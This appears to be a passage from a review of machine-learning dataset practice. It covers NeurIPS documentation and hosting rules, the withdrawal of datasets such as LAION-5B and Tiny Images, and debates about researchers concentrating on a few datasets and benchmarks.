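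Language models can draft much of the record from the paper. In Arda and colleagues' test, volunteers rated the model's entry fully correct 83% of the time, although they saw its answer before they checked the paper, which may have made them lenient. Their most common complaint was that an entry was incomplete, and fewer than 10% of the complaints were about invented information. Newer models will probably do better, but none can recover what the authors never wrote down. In those 102 papers, 28% of the fields had no answer in the text. Limits were discussed in 95% of the papers, but only 43% described the annotators and 26% gave the period of collection. If a field is compulsory, authors will at least notice the gap while they still remember the answer.

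### Where the data went

The 2025 rule coincided with a large change in where authors hosted their data. The table compares the counts by Wu and colleagues with those by Al Attrach and colleagues, who examined all 497 papers the track accepted in 2025. A dash means the researchers did not report that host separately.

| Host | 2021–2023 (238 papers) | 2025 (497 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 (8%) | 321 (65%) |
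| Kaggle | 8 (3%) | 36 (7%) |
| Dataverse | – | 11 (2%) |
| Zenodo | 34 (14%) | 4 (1%) |
| GitHub | 33 (14%) | 19 (4%) |
| Personal or laboratory website | 44 (18%) | – |
| Google Drive | 32 (13%) | – |
| DOI or other registry | – | 34 (7%) |
| No public dataset address | – | 72 (14%) |

Hugging Face was growing quickly anyway, so its growth can't all be due to the rule. But the rule gave authors a strong reason to stop using Google Drive and personal websites, which don't keep version records or provide a standard description of the dataset. Wu and colleagues had needed a search engine to find some datasets because neither the paper nor its supplement gave an address, and in one case both of the published links were dead.

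Zenodo's decline is less welcome, because Zenodo gives every dataset a DOI and the end of Papers with Code showed the risk of relying on a company's free service. Uploaders can also remove their datasets from large platforms. When Al Attrach and colleagues drew a trial sample of the 2025 datasets, the uploader of one Kaggle dataset had already removed it.

NeurIPS reports that over 80% of the papers accepted in 2025 used Hugging Face, Kaggle, Dataverse or OpenML. The table lists 368 papers on these hosts, or 74% of the 497, with no separate count for OpenML. The figures agree if NeurIPS left out the papers without a public address, because 368 is 87% of the remaining 425. NeurIPS also reports that 13% of papers used self-hosted or custom sites. This may be the same group that the table lists under GitHub and other registries, which make up 12% of the 425.

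Most of the 72 papers without an address probably didn't break the rule. Many present a method, a software framework or a testing procedure and have no data to host. According to NeurIPS, 84% of accepted papers introduced a new dataset, so about 80 did not. The two groups may not contain the same papers, but they are similar in size.

Al Attrach and colleagues retrieved a Croissant file for 426 papers, or 86%. Three of these papers had no address, so 423 of the 425 papers with an address had a file. Compliance was therefore almost complete among papers with public data to describe. But the researchers fetched the files from the hosts, and the largest hosts generate them automatically, so the count is a poor measure of how much the authors wrote themselves.

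The contents of the files were less complete. NeurIPS found that the licence was missing from 11.9% of initial submissions, the description from 4.9% and the web address from 3.5%. A valid file can have an empty licence field, and authors could fill the gaps before publication, so these figures are compatible with the near-complete count of files. They do suggest that licences are a persistent problem. Wu and colleagues checked the paper, its supplement and the host for each of 238 papers and could not find a licence for 36 of them (their table says 30), which is 13% to 15%. When there was a licence, it was usually in an appendix or supplement, where someone who found the dataset through a search might not see it.

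### How complete the documentation is

Before Croissant became compulsory, the track relied mainly on recommendations, the best known of which was to include a datasheet. Wu and colleagues found datasheets with 48% of the dataset papers from 2021, 62% from 2022 and 53% of a sample from 2023. They checked only what authors had submitted, so they would have missed any datasheet that was only on the dataset's own page.

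That was still far more than other publications achieved on some questions. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) compared 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track with 4,041 from two data journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*. It used a language model to check whether each paper addressed a topic. For social concerns and the people in the data, it counted only journal papers whose data involved people.

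| Topic | Data journals | NeurIPS track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on generalisation | 8% | 65% |
| Social concerns, such as bias or privacy | 12% | 58% |
| Maintenance | 0.4% | 54% |
| The people in the data | 64% | 38% |
| The people who collected it | 4% | 3% |
| The people who labelled it | 4% | 2% |

The researchers checked about 1% of the journal papers by hand and found that the model was right about limits and social concerns 95% of the time. A 5% error rate could distort a figure as low as 8%, but it can't explain a gap of 57 percentage points.

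The most likely reason for the gap is that NeurIPS asked authors for the information. The data journals' instructions cover possible uses and sources, and more than 96% of the journal papers described both. The instructions say much less about limits or maintenance, and few authors volunteered anything. Asking doesn't always work, since almost no authors said who collected and labelled the data, even though the frameworks that NeurIPS recommends include those questions. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues counted a topic as present however briefly a paper mentioned it, so one vague sentence about limits scored the same as a full page.

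Bhardwaj and colleagues drew up a list of 18 things that a well-kept dataset should document, based on the practice of libraries and archives, and refined it on 30 datasets from the track. They then used it to assess another 30, ten each from 2021, 2022 and 2023, with two reviewers per dataset. The best dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. All 30 came with an explanation of their purpose, and reviewers passed the descriptions of collection, processing and labelling in 93% of assessments. None met the standard for measuring the environmental impact of making the dataset, or for stating how its authors' backgrounds might have influenced it.

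Those two points lower every score. A dataset that failed only those two would score 89%, and the best one came close to that. Many researchers would also dispute that a collection of galaxy images needs a statement about its makers' backgrounds, so the low scores partly reflect a disagreement about what good documentation includes.

The median share of minimum standards that a dataset met fell from 78% in 2021 to 67% and then 61%, although the rules had become stricter. The share with a datasheet or similar document fell from 80% to 50%. With only ten datasets a year, that is a drop from eight to five, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues' larger sample shows no steady decline. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no improvement, but even that is a poor result for the track, which had added requirements to get better documentation.

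### Whether good documentation means good data

Winata and colleagues object that even a complete datasheet doesn't show whether a dataset is good. Its questions are open-ended, and it sets no standard for the answers. For example, a Croissant file for the 1994 version of the German Credit data could have passed a validator as long as the housing column matched its stated type, even though the documentation mislabeled renters as owners.

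Experts tried Winata and colleagues' scoring guides on 100 NeurIPS submissions from 2022 to 2024, including rejected papers. A similar share of accepted and rejected papers described instructions for collecting or labelling the data. The researchers take this as a sign that the track's policy influences even the papers it rejects. It could equally mean that reviewers gave such instructions little weight, or that weak datasets have them as often as strong ones.

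The exercise also showed how hard it is to replace written descriptions with scores. A second expert had checked every assessment, but when the researchers re-examined 100 entries with the help of a language model, 26% were still wrong. One frequent mistake was recording human-written labels as model-generated. If specialists with a scoring guide can't reliably tell from a paper who labelled the data, the paper is probably unclear, and a numerical score would hide that.

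Defenders of documentation can reply that missing documentation is informative. Kaggle's stroke table did not state where its data came from, which was reason enough to keep the data out of medicine. A compulsory form would have forced the uploader to leave a visible blank or invent an answer. Some people will invent one, but readers can check and disprove a specific false claim, such as the name of a clinic.

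They can also reply that no dataset is good for every purpose. Scans from a single hospital may be ideal for studying that hospital's scanner but useless for a national screening programme. Readers can learn this from an honest statement of limits but not from a single quality score. This is the best argument for the Responsible AI fields, and it makes the 65% in the NeurIPS track more valuable than it looks, provided the statements are specific.

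A weaker reply is that documentation improves the data itself, because makers who must answer questions notice problems earlier. Hardt and Recht list this among the aims of datasheets. It would work only if makers wrote the datasheets while building the dataset. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that makers often write up their plans afterwards and record what they decided but not why. They also warn that an audit of documents can turn into box-ticking.

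The most practical response is to combine the description with tests of the data. *Datasheets for AI and medical datasets (DAIMS)* (2025) does this for medical tables by adding to the datasheet a list of 24 requirements for clean data and a program that checks some of them. Such a program can detect poorly organized data but not fabricated patient records.

Someone therefore has to compare the record with the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a separate documentation reviewer, at first only for papers that another reviewer has flagged. With practice, they took about an hour to assess each dataset. At that rate, reviewing all 1,995 submissions in 2025 would have taken about 2,000 hours, or 45 minutes for each of the track's 2,680 reviewers.

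## Who answers for a dataset after publication

NeurIPS inspects a dataset's documentation before publication, but people go on using the dataset for years. Its website may close, someone shown in it may object, or a researcher may find that it contains illegal pictures. Stewardship means looking after a dataset after publication. It includes revision, in which the makers correct the data or its description and release a new version, and deprecation, the formal withdrawal of a dataset with a notice that nobody should use it any longer.

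When Vanschoren and Yeung announced the NeurIPS track in 2021, they required authors to keep their data accessible and to maintain it, for instance by "resolving rights violations". These duties can conflict. If a dataset contains photographs that its authors had no right to publish, they can resolve the violation only by removing data they promised to keep accessible. Vanschoren and Yeung did not say which duty comes first, how fast authors must act, or what NeurIPS would do about authors who ignored a complaint.

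### Dividing the work

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) argue in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that dataset authors can't do all of this alone. The paper separates blame from responsibility, because someone who did not cause a harm may still be well placed to prevent it. On this view, several groups have duties because each controls something different.

| Group | What it can do | What limits it |
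|---|---|---|
| Creators | Correct the data, change the licence, restrict access, announce a withdrawal | They can't recall copies that others have downloaded |
| Hosts | Remove the files and post a warning in their place | They control only their own site |
| Conferences | Reject papers that use a withdrawn dataset | Companies can use the data without submitting a paper |
| Users | Check a dataset's status, follow its terms, name exactly what they used | They can't act on a withdrawal that nobody announced |

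Egele and colleagues advise teams to decide who will own the rights and who will be legally responsible before collecting any data. These questions are much harder to settle once the students have graduated and the grant has ended.

Some problems with a dataset arise only because the world changes after its release. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs released in 2007, tests whether a program can tell that two pictures show the same person. Its makers presented it as diverse, since most earlier collections came from laboratories. Programs then performed too badly to sell. As they improved, companies began to advertise their scores on the dataset. In 2019 the makers stressed how little diversity it had and added a notice that nobody should use it to conclude that a program is fit for commercial use. No reviewer in 2007 could reasonably have asked for that notice.

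### LAION-5B, from prize to withdrawal

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, took the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It kept only the pairs that scored high enough on CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits a picture. In 2022 the LAION-5B paper won one of the NeurIPS track's two awards for outstanding work. Agarwal, Oh and colleagues explained in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* that researchers needed a dataset of this size to study models that combine images and language, and had never before had open access to one.

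In the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, LAION wrote that the data included sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, which it had tagged with imperfect software. Nobody had told the people in the pictures that they were in the dataset. The University of Washington had advised that the work needed no ethics board review, because the images were public and the team had no contact with the people in them. According to the datasheet, NeurIPS's ethics review found "no serious ethical issues".

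LAION also insisted that the uncurated data was for research only and that nobody should put a model trained on it into a product. But it released its list under CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use. One of its two sponsors was Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. Thiel and his colleagues at Stanford compared the images' hashes with those of abuse images already known to child-protection organisations, and used software to find further candidates. The researchers did not view the images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection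 confirmed matches where it could. The final count was 1,008 working links, or about one in 5.8 million of the links in the dataset.

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December. LAION (2023) called this a temporary precaution and added, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European law required the immediate deletion of such material. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg journalists a day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn whoever maintains a faulty system first, so that the fault can be fixed before the public hears of it, and LAION had a fair case for the same treatment. But it could hardly have been surprised by the finding itself, because 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders showed they knew that such images might be in their data.

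The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, followed on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, and more from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 from the Stanford report. It could do this without opening any links because it had calculated hashes for every image in early 2023 as a safeguard against tampering. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit and thinks most of the additional links were already dead. The limit covers only images that the organisations knew about by July 2024. Because the lists omit unreported images, LAION also removed about 65 million pairs, or 1.1%, that its software rated as probably unsafe and whose text contained suspicious words.

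Re-LAION-5B also leaves out some lawful pictures that raised privacy concerns. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found personal photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the original dataset, and warned that models trained on photographs of real children can produce convincing fakes of any child. LAION says it received 399 links and could confirm private information in only some of them, but removed every match. People who want the new dataset must state where they work and agree to use it for research, which LAION could have required in 2022.

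### What reviewers could have caught

Reviewers could not realistically have found the illegal images by looking. They would have had to view about four million randomly chosen pictures for an even chance of seeing one of the 1,008, which would take 46 days without a break at one picture per second. Downloading such images is also a crime in many countries.

Peer reviewers could have asked whether LAION had compared its links with the hash lists that child-protection organisations keep, even though only specialists could have made the comparison. Asking could have revealed that the check was missing, because LAION had relied mainly on its own filters. After the clean-up, LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough and advised other dataset makers to obtain hash lists. A check that found no matches in 2022 would not have ruled out later ones, because the lists grow as people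 report more images.

The privacy problem was visible without an audit, because LAION had stated in the datasheet that it told nobody about the collection and that people in the photographs might never have agreed to anyone putting them online. It offered a form for requesting removal, but people can't use the form unless they know about the dataset, and small children can't use it at all. The ethics reviewers had the essential facts a year and a half before Human Rights Watch showed who some of these people were, and they evidently accepted that public pictures were fair to collect. They could also have noticed that the licence allowed uses that the datasheet forbade.

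Reviewers see a dataset only after its makers have collected it, when it is too late to ask permission from everyone in a very large dataset. Peng and colleagues tentatively suggest that conferences let researchers submit a plan for a dataset before collecting it, as some journals do for experiments. This would suit a hospital recruiting patients better than a team that has already collected its data from the web.

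Some conferences now ask authors what safeguards accompany any release with a high risk of misuse. The question appears in a checklist reprinted in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples. Under the checklist, researchers who release datasets taken from the internet should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. They need only make a good-faith effort, so a team with a home-made filter could still give an acceptable answer.

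### Tiny Images and the datasets made from it

Tiny Images was a dataset of 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels square, collected by searching the web for the words in WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. WordNet contains slurs, and these became labels. Pictures of real people carried labels such as "rape suspect". Reviewers, or anyone else, could have found the offensive labels in an afternoon by searching the list, but the dataset was in use for over a decade before Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane published a critique in 2020.

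The makers of Tiny Images decided against revising the dataset because the pictures were too small for anyone to find and remove all the offensive ones. They took it offline, explained why in a letter on its website, and asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared this with five other cases and found that only the makers of Tiny Images had told people what to do with the data they already had. The table adds LAION-5B.

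| Dataset | Complaint | What the makers did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Offensive labels for people | Removed over 600,000 images in 2019; blurred faces in 2021 | 1,593 categories were potentially offensive |
| Tiny Images | Slurs and offensive pictures | Withdrew it in 2020 | Offensive content in pictures too small to check |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Faces taken from the web without consent | Deleted it in 2019 | Told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over" |
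| DukeMTMC | People filmed on a university campus without consent | Deleted it in 2019 | Apologised in the student newspaper |
| MegaFace | Possible breach of an Illinois privacy law | Stopped distributing it | Goals met; upkeep a burden |
| HRT Transgender | YouTube videos used without their makers' consent | Removed the page | It held only links, and access had already ended |
| LAION-5B | Links to illegal images | Withdrew it in 2023; released a cleaned version in 2024 | Illegal content |

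Researchers still use datasets made from Tiny Images, the best known being CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday categories such as ships and frogs. The 2026 paper on tracing training examples used CIFAR-10 and answered the question about safeguards by calling it "a standard public benchmark dataset". This is reasonable because the slurs in Tiny Images did not carry over into the ten harmless categories. A rule against everything derived from a withdrawn dataset would ban CIFAR-10 for no benefit, but without any rule, users have to guess whether the original makers' request applies to them.

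### Why copies outlast a withdrawal

The best evidence on what happens after a dataset is withdrawn comes from two that their makers took down in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about ten million pictures of supposed celebrities, many of whom were private citizens. DukeMTMC was footage from cameras on Duke University's campus, meant for testing programs that follow people from one camera to the next. Peng and colleagues examined a fifth of the papers they had found citing each dataset or datasets derived from it. Among those published in 2020, 54 had used MS-Celeb-1M in some form and 73 had used DukeMTMC, which suggests totals of roughly 270 and 365 papers for that year.

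Some of those researchers had probably begun work before April 2019, so the numbers exaggerate how many ignored the withdrawal. Many may also never have heard of it. Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 72 were of derived datasets, mostly DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version that others had made automatically from the original. Someone who downloaded that version had no reason to visit the Duke website, and would have found only an error there. Derived datasets are common. In a later Princeton CITP post, *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Narayanan counts at least 20 that incorporate Labeled Faces in the Wild.

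Deleting a dataset without notice can even remove protections. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M forbade people to pass the data on, but the licence was on the website that Microsoft emptied. Luccioni and colleagues found that someone had put the dataset on a file-sharing site within two months. Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories offering models trained on it, only three of which repeated the original restriction to non-commercial research.

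Trained models are harder to deal with than copies of a dataset, because deleting a picture does not remove what a model has learned from it. Holders of old copies or derived datasets can delete every link missing from LAION's cleaned list. Because the missing links include millions of innocent ones, comparing the old and new lists doesn't reveal which links led to illegal images. Nothing comparable exists for a finished model, although researchers are working on ways to remove what a model has learned from particular data. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that platforms could stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, particularly where people often used it to make abusive images. Regulators can also order a company to delete its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Ever delete the face-recognition models it had built from its customers' pictures,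 as well as the pictures of customers who had closed their accounts.

### A standard procedure for withdrawal

Luccioni and colleagues propose that the makers of a withdrawn dataset publish a report with six parts: the reasons, a plan for carrying out the withdrawal and limiting its side effects, a way to appeal, a timetable, rules for later access, and a check by conferences on new papers. A permanent identifier would still lead to the report after the data is gone, and a central register would list every withdrawal. Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to display the report where the data used to be, instead of an error page like the one Kaggle left in place of its stroke photographs.

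The proposal includes a worked example, an invented collection of six million faces called FaceFeels. Its makers email everyone who downloaded it, ask other sites to remove it within 30 days, and accept appeals during that time. They keep one copy for researchers who study its harms. This procedure would have helped with DukeMTMC, whose users mostly needed to be notified. It fits LAION-5B less well, since nobody can leave illegal images online for 30 days or keep them for later study. Luccioni and colleagues allow faster action where the harm is urgent. In such a case, the useful parts of the proposal are the explanation, the instructions to users and the replacement, all of which LAION provided.

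*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from harmful data to bad tests, proposing to retire benchmarks that have too many wrong labels or an outdated task. One example is the virology section of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, where an earlier study found errors in 57% of the questions it analysed. The paper also proposes letting outsiders such as the European Union's AI Office publish lists of deprecated benchmarks, with reasons and a right of appeal, because makers sometimes abandon a benchmark or want to protect their reputations. Retiring a test is also easier than retiring training data, since developers can run an existing model on a new test without retraining it.

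### Whether conferences should police datasets

The argument for involving conferences is that dataset makers and hosts cannot do enough on their own. Makers lose interest or disappear, and a host can remove a dataset only from its own site. Nearly all academic researchers want to publish, so a conference that refuses papers based on withdrawn datasets removes the main reason to use them. Luccioni and colleagues propose that authors declare that they used no withdrawn datasets, or that they had permission to use them, or risk rejection. Peng and colleagues would also have authors justify their choice of dataset. NeurIPS has a particular reason to get involved because it gave LAION-5B a prize that encouraged people to use it.

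The most obvious objection is the money and work involved. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* predicts that independent data stewards would struggle to get funding and recognition. Extra duties could also discourage people from making datasets, as some dataset makers told Peng and colleagues. How serious the objection is depends on what the conference takes on. Cleaning LAION-5B took over eight months and the help of several outside organisations, which no programme committee could manage for hundreds of datasets a year. Keeping a list of withdrawn datasets and asking authors to check it takes far less work.

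Even an easy check fails if nobody can tell which dataset a paper used. Peng and colleagues could not identify the dataset in 42 of 446 cases, and none of the 38 datasets they checked for a DOI or other stable identifier had one. The 2025 hosting rule at NeurIPS should make new datasets easier to identify, but it doesn't help with older ones that people still use.

Others may doubt that a conference has the authority to condemn a dataset. It doesn't own the data, laws differ between countries, and the parties may disagree about the facts, as LAION and Human Rights Watch did about what some of the 399 links showed. A conference that has published or praised a dataset is also poorly placed to judge it. But a conference already decides which papers to accept, and it could enforce only those withdrawals that makers, courts or regulators have announced. That would not cover datasets whose makers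 have vanished or refuse to act. For those, San Joaquin and colleagues suggest a board of independent experts, a named contact and a deadline for settling appeals.

Reproducibility is a harder problem, because if a dataset disappears, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it or investigate what models learned from it. A closed archive for approved researchers solves this for Tiny Images or DukeMTMC, but not for illegal images. A revised version helps, though a model trained on Re-LAION-5B will not exactly match one trained on the original LAION-5B, which had at least 65 million more image-text pairs.

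Thiel could audit LAION-5B because anyone could download it, but outsiders cannot inspect the private collections that some companies train on. If conferences punish only the faults that people can find, dataset makers will have a reason to publish less. Conferences could reduce that risk by treating quick, well-explained corrections as good stewardship and rejecting only authors who use a dataset after its makers have asked them to stop.

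## Whether research crowds onto too few datasets

A faulty dataset does more damage when a whole field depends on it. MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace, which their makers took down, were among the eight most popular datasets in face-recognition research. Some critics think researchers throughout machine learning rely on too few datasets, and that this narrows the problems they study and the methods they try. Defenders reply that researchers can compare methods only if many of them use the same data.

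### How to measure concentration

Dataset use is concentrated when a few datasets account for most of the experiments in a field. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Suppose a field has $n$ datasets, researchers have used dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, and the average number of uses is $\bar{x}$. The coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

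The numerator adds up the differences in use between all pairs of datasets, counting each pair twice. If researchers use five datasets twice each, every difference is zero, and so is $G$. If one dataset has six uses and the other four have one each, the first differs from each of the others by 5. Those four pairs, counted twice, add up to 40. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 2 = 100, so $G$ is 0.4.

If all ten uses went to one of the five datasets, the formula would give only 0.8, so researchers often multiply the result by $n/(n-1)$ to make complete concentration score 1. This correction raises the 0.4 to 0.5.

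The coefficient measures how unevenly use is spread across datasets, rather than the number of datasets. If a field has only two datasets and uses each five times, it scores 0, although it is crowded in the ordinary sense. The score can also rise when research spreads out. Suppose researchers use five datasets twice each, then keep those and add five new ones, which they use once each. The uncorrected coefficient rises from 0 to 0.17, although they now test on twice as many datasets.

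### Dataset use from 2015 to 2020

Koch, Denton and colleagues made the first count of this kind across machine learning in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). The paper won a best-paper award in the NeurIPS track's first year, according to AIhub's interview with Bernard Koch, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). Koch is also one of the two historians of benchmarking, with Peterson.

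Koch and colleagues downloaded the Papers with Code data in June 2021. The site's users had labelled papers with tasks, such as face recognition or machine translation. The researchers treated all the papers under one broad task as a community, and kept the 133 tasks with more than 34 papers. They left out datasets that only their makers had used. They also left out any use where the paper and dataset shared no task, because the site's software sometimes recorded a mention of a dataset as a use. That left 26,691 papers and 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets.

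In 2020 the median task had a corrected coefficient of 0.60, so its dataset use was more unequal than in the example where one dataset has six uses and the others have one each. After adjusting for each task's size and age, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Concentration grew more slowly in language processing, and whether the researchers found any growth there depended on the statistical model they used.

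The coefficient can't establish that research is concentrating on "fewer and fewer datasets", as Koch and colleagues describe the trend. They adjusted for the number of papers in a task but not the number of datasets, so part of the rise could come from new datasets that attracted few users. A second measure of evenness showed the same trend, but it reacts to rarely used new datasets in the same way. The study does show that popular datasets kept a disproportionate share of the work while others appeared.

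The researchers also counted how often papers borrowed a dataset from another task. For example, ImageNet's creators designed it for recognising and locating objects, but others also use it to test image generators. The table shows results for the median task in each group. "Methodology" covers general techniques, such as adapting a model from one problem to another.

| Group of tasks | Share of papers that borrow a dataset | Share of datasets made for the task itself |
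|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Most research communities create more datasets than they import from other tasks, but use the imported ones more. For example, if a task has three datasets of its own, each used in one paper, and one imported dataset used in seven, then 75% of its datasets are its own but 70% of its papers use the imported one. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.5% of papers used a dataset designed for the task.

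Borrowing a dataset from another task can be harmless. Some researchers add labels that fit the new task, while others use the data unchanged, and the count of borrowing includes both. Koch told AIhub that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset and still choose a famous one, because a paper needs a widely recognised dataset to seem legitimate. If that is common, some of the borrowing weakens the evidence.

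Datasets from twelve institutions, out of roughly 400, accounted for more than half of all uses. Most of the twelve were elite Western universities and companies. According to Koch, they mostly owed their position to one or two datasets each, so the figure reflects the popularity of a few datasets more than a continuing power to set the research agenda. Funders' interests can still shape a field for years. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government provided all the funding for four of the eight main face datasets, which accounted for about a third of the uses.

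Papers with Code included only 59% of the papers from ten leading conferences, though those papers had received 89% of the citations. Coverage rose from 39% of papers from 2015 to 69% of those from 2020, so the later years contain more obscure work, which could affect the trend. Koch stressed that the study measured how large the risks of concentration might be and did not test whether any harm had occurred.

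Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, found similar inequality in data from the same website. Among language datasets with first results from 2018, the top 22% had as many papers as all the others combined. When datasets of every age are included, the top 10% of language datasets had as many papers as the rest, as did the top 5% of computer vision datasets. Age explains part of this inequality, because older datasets have had longer to gain users. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticism of benchmarks, cites the same study as finding that only a small minority of 3,765 benchmarks became widely used.

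### The monoculture argument

Koch and Peterson go further and argue that benchmarking turned machine learning into a monoculture of ever larger deep-learning models. They take the word from farming, where growing a single crop can give high yields but reduces variety.

Koch and Peterson start their argument from the dominance of predictive accuracy, which doesn't account for how much data or electricity a method needs. They point out that older papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs. This is a fair description of common practice, although benchmarks can also score efficiency.

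Researchers then come under pressure to publish small improvements on the best existing method, though this didn't produce a monoculture at first. From the late 1980s until 2012, the field relied on benchmarks but still had several competing families of methods. Koch and Peterson explain that computers and datasets were too small for any family to perform much better than the rest, and that reviewers and theorists still valued other qualities.

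Graphics processors and large datasets changed this, because neural networks kept improving as they grew and competing methods could not use the new hardware as effectively. The argument therefore depends on cheap computing as much as on benchmarks.

Large companies had the most data and computers, so they gained influence over the field. Koch and Peterson interviewed people at Apple, Google and Microsoft, who said this influence had kept the field focused on larger models. Companies could rely on gains from adding data and computing power, whereas searching for a new idea might lead nowhere. The interviews are good evidence of how people inside these companies saw their incentives, but we can't tell from them what the companies would have funded without benchmarks.

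Koch and Peterson argue that mathematical theory and peer review both lost influence, though they might have protected other approaches. Their main evidence for the resulting monoculture is a count of publications, in which deep learning's rivals produced no fewer papers than before but made up a smaller share of the field. This could mean that deep learning crowded them out, or that newcomers sensibly chose a better method. Koch and Peterson say that nobody can answer whether a monoculture produces better or worse knowledge than open-ended research, but they concede that this one brought the field closer to its original goal of general AI.

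The monoculture of methods that Koch and Peterson describe is a different problem from crowding onto a few datasets. If researchers used a thousand datasets equally but rewarded only accuracy, the same methods would probably win. Adding datasets would therefore do little about the monoculture, though metrics that reward other qualities might do more.

### The case for using the same data

A shared dataset lets readers compare methods and spares most laboratories the cost of collecting data, which Koch says can reach millions of dollars. Some data, such as records from self-driving cars, exists in only a few places. Popular datasets also get more scrutiny, and Koch and colleagues accept that researchers need to concentrate somewhat on a benchmark to find out whether it is good.

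A trusted score can also get an unfashionable method accepted within a year or two, as it did for statistical speech recognition and for AlexNet. LeCun defended judging methods by their results in 2017, after two prize-winning researchers compared deep learning to alchemy because so little theory explained it. He replied that rejecting better-performing methods because nobody yet understands them is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

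Research on satellite images shows what can happen when a field has no common datasets. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) counted 1,046 evaluations on 401 benchmarks. The three most popular benchmarks accounted for only 10.6% of the evaluations, and 35% of the papers used none of the top ten. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. With so little overlap, readers can't tell which model is best.

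The Gini coefficient for these benchmarks was 0.51, not far below the 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found in the median task. A field that crowds onto a few datasets can therefore have a similar coefficient to one that scatters across hundreds. Telling them apart also requires knowing how many datasets two papers typically have in common.

Researchers need some shared datasets to compare methods, but those datasets don't have to dominate the field. Every paper could test on the same two or three datasets and add others that suit its own problem. Readers could then compare methods directly and see how each one performs on other data, although the shared test sets might still become less reliable with repeated use.

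### Position papers on both sides

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that an idea may turn out to be valuable for a purpose nobody foresaw, but only if someone preserves it until then. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete until one produces realistic images, did not claim to beat existing methods, but it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

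Lotfi and colleagues admit that they can't name an idea that was lost because of benchmarks, since nobody can observe work that never happened. They compare their argument to the case for protecting species whose value is still unknown. But all the ideas in their examples survived, and NeurIPS accepted the 2014 paper without a record score, so the examples are better evidence that benchmarks can delay recognition of good ideas than that they eliminate them. The argument is stronger for newer questions, such as whether a system is safe or interpretable, because people disagree about what those words mean and an early benchmark could commit the field to a poor definition.

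Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but make publication depend less on them. They propose that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and performance, accept the best from each list, and choose partly by lottery among papers of nearly equal merit. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, proposes that reviewers ask whether an experiment reveals a pattern that an idea predicts. A small experiment can often do this, which would help researchers who can't afford to train large models. Benchmarks would still be used to check whether a finding holds more widely.

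Other researchers want better shared tests. In the title of a 2025 position paper cited by Lotfi and colleagues, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues warn that graph learning (machine learning on networks, such as molecules) "will lose relevance due to poor benchmarks". Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, call benchmarks public infrastructure and propose a score to help developers choose among them. The score combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room for improvement it leaves and how many capable models have results reported for it.

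Zhu and colleagues also provide evidence on concentration. They collected 416 candidate benchmarks from official reports on 117 language models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only 158 passed their checks, which included having results from at least three models. The figures below are for some well-known benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models with reported results, out of 117 |
|---|---|---|
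| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 61 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 56 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 47 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 10 |
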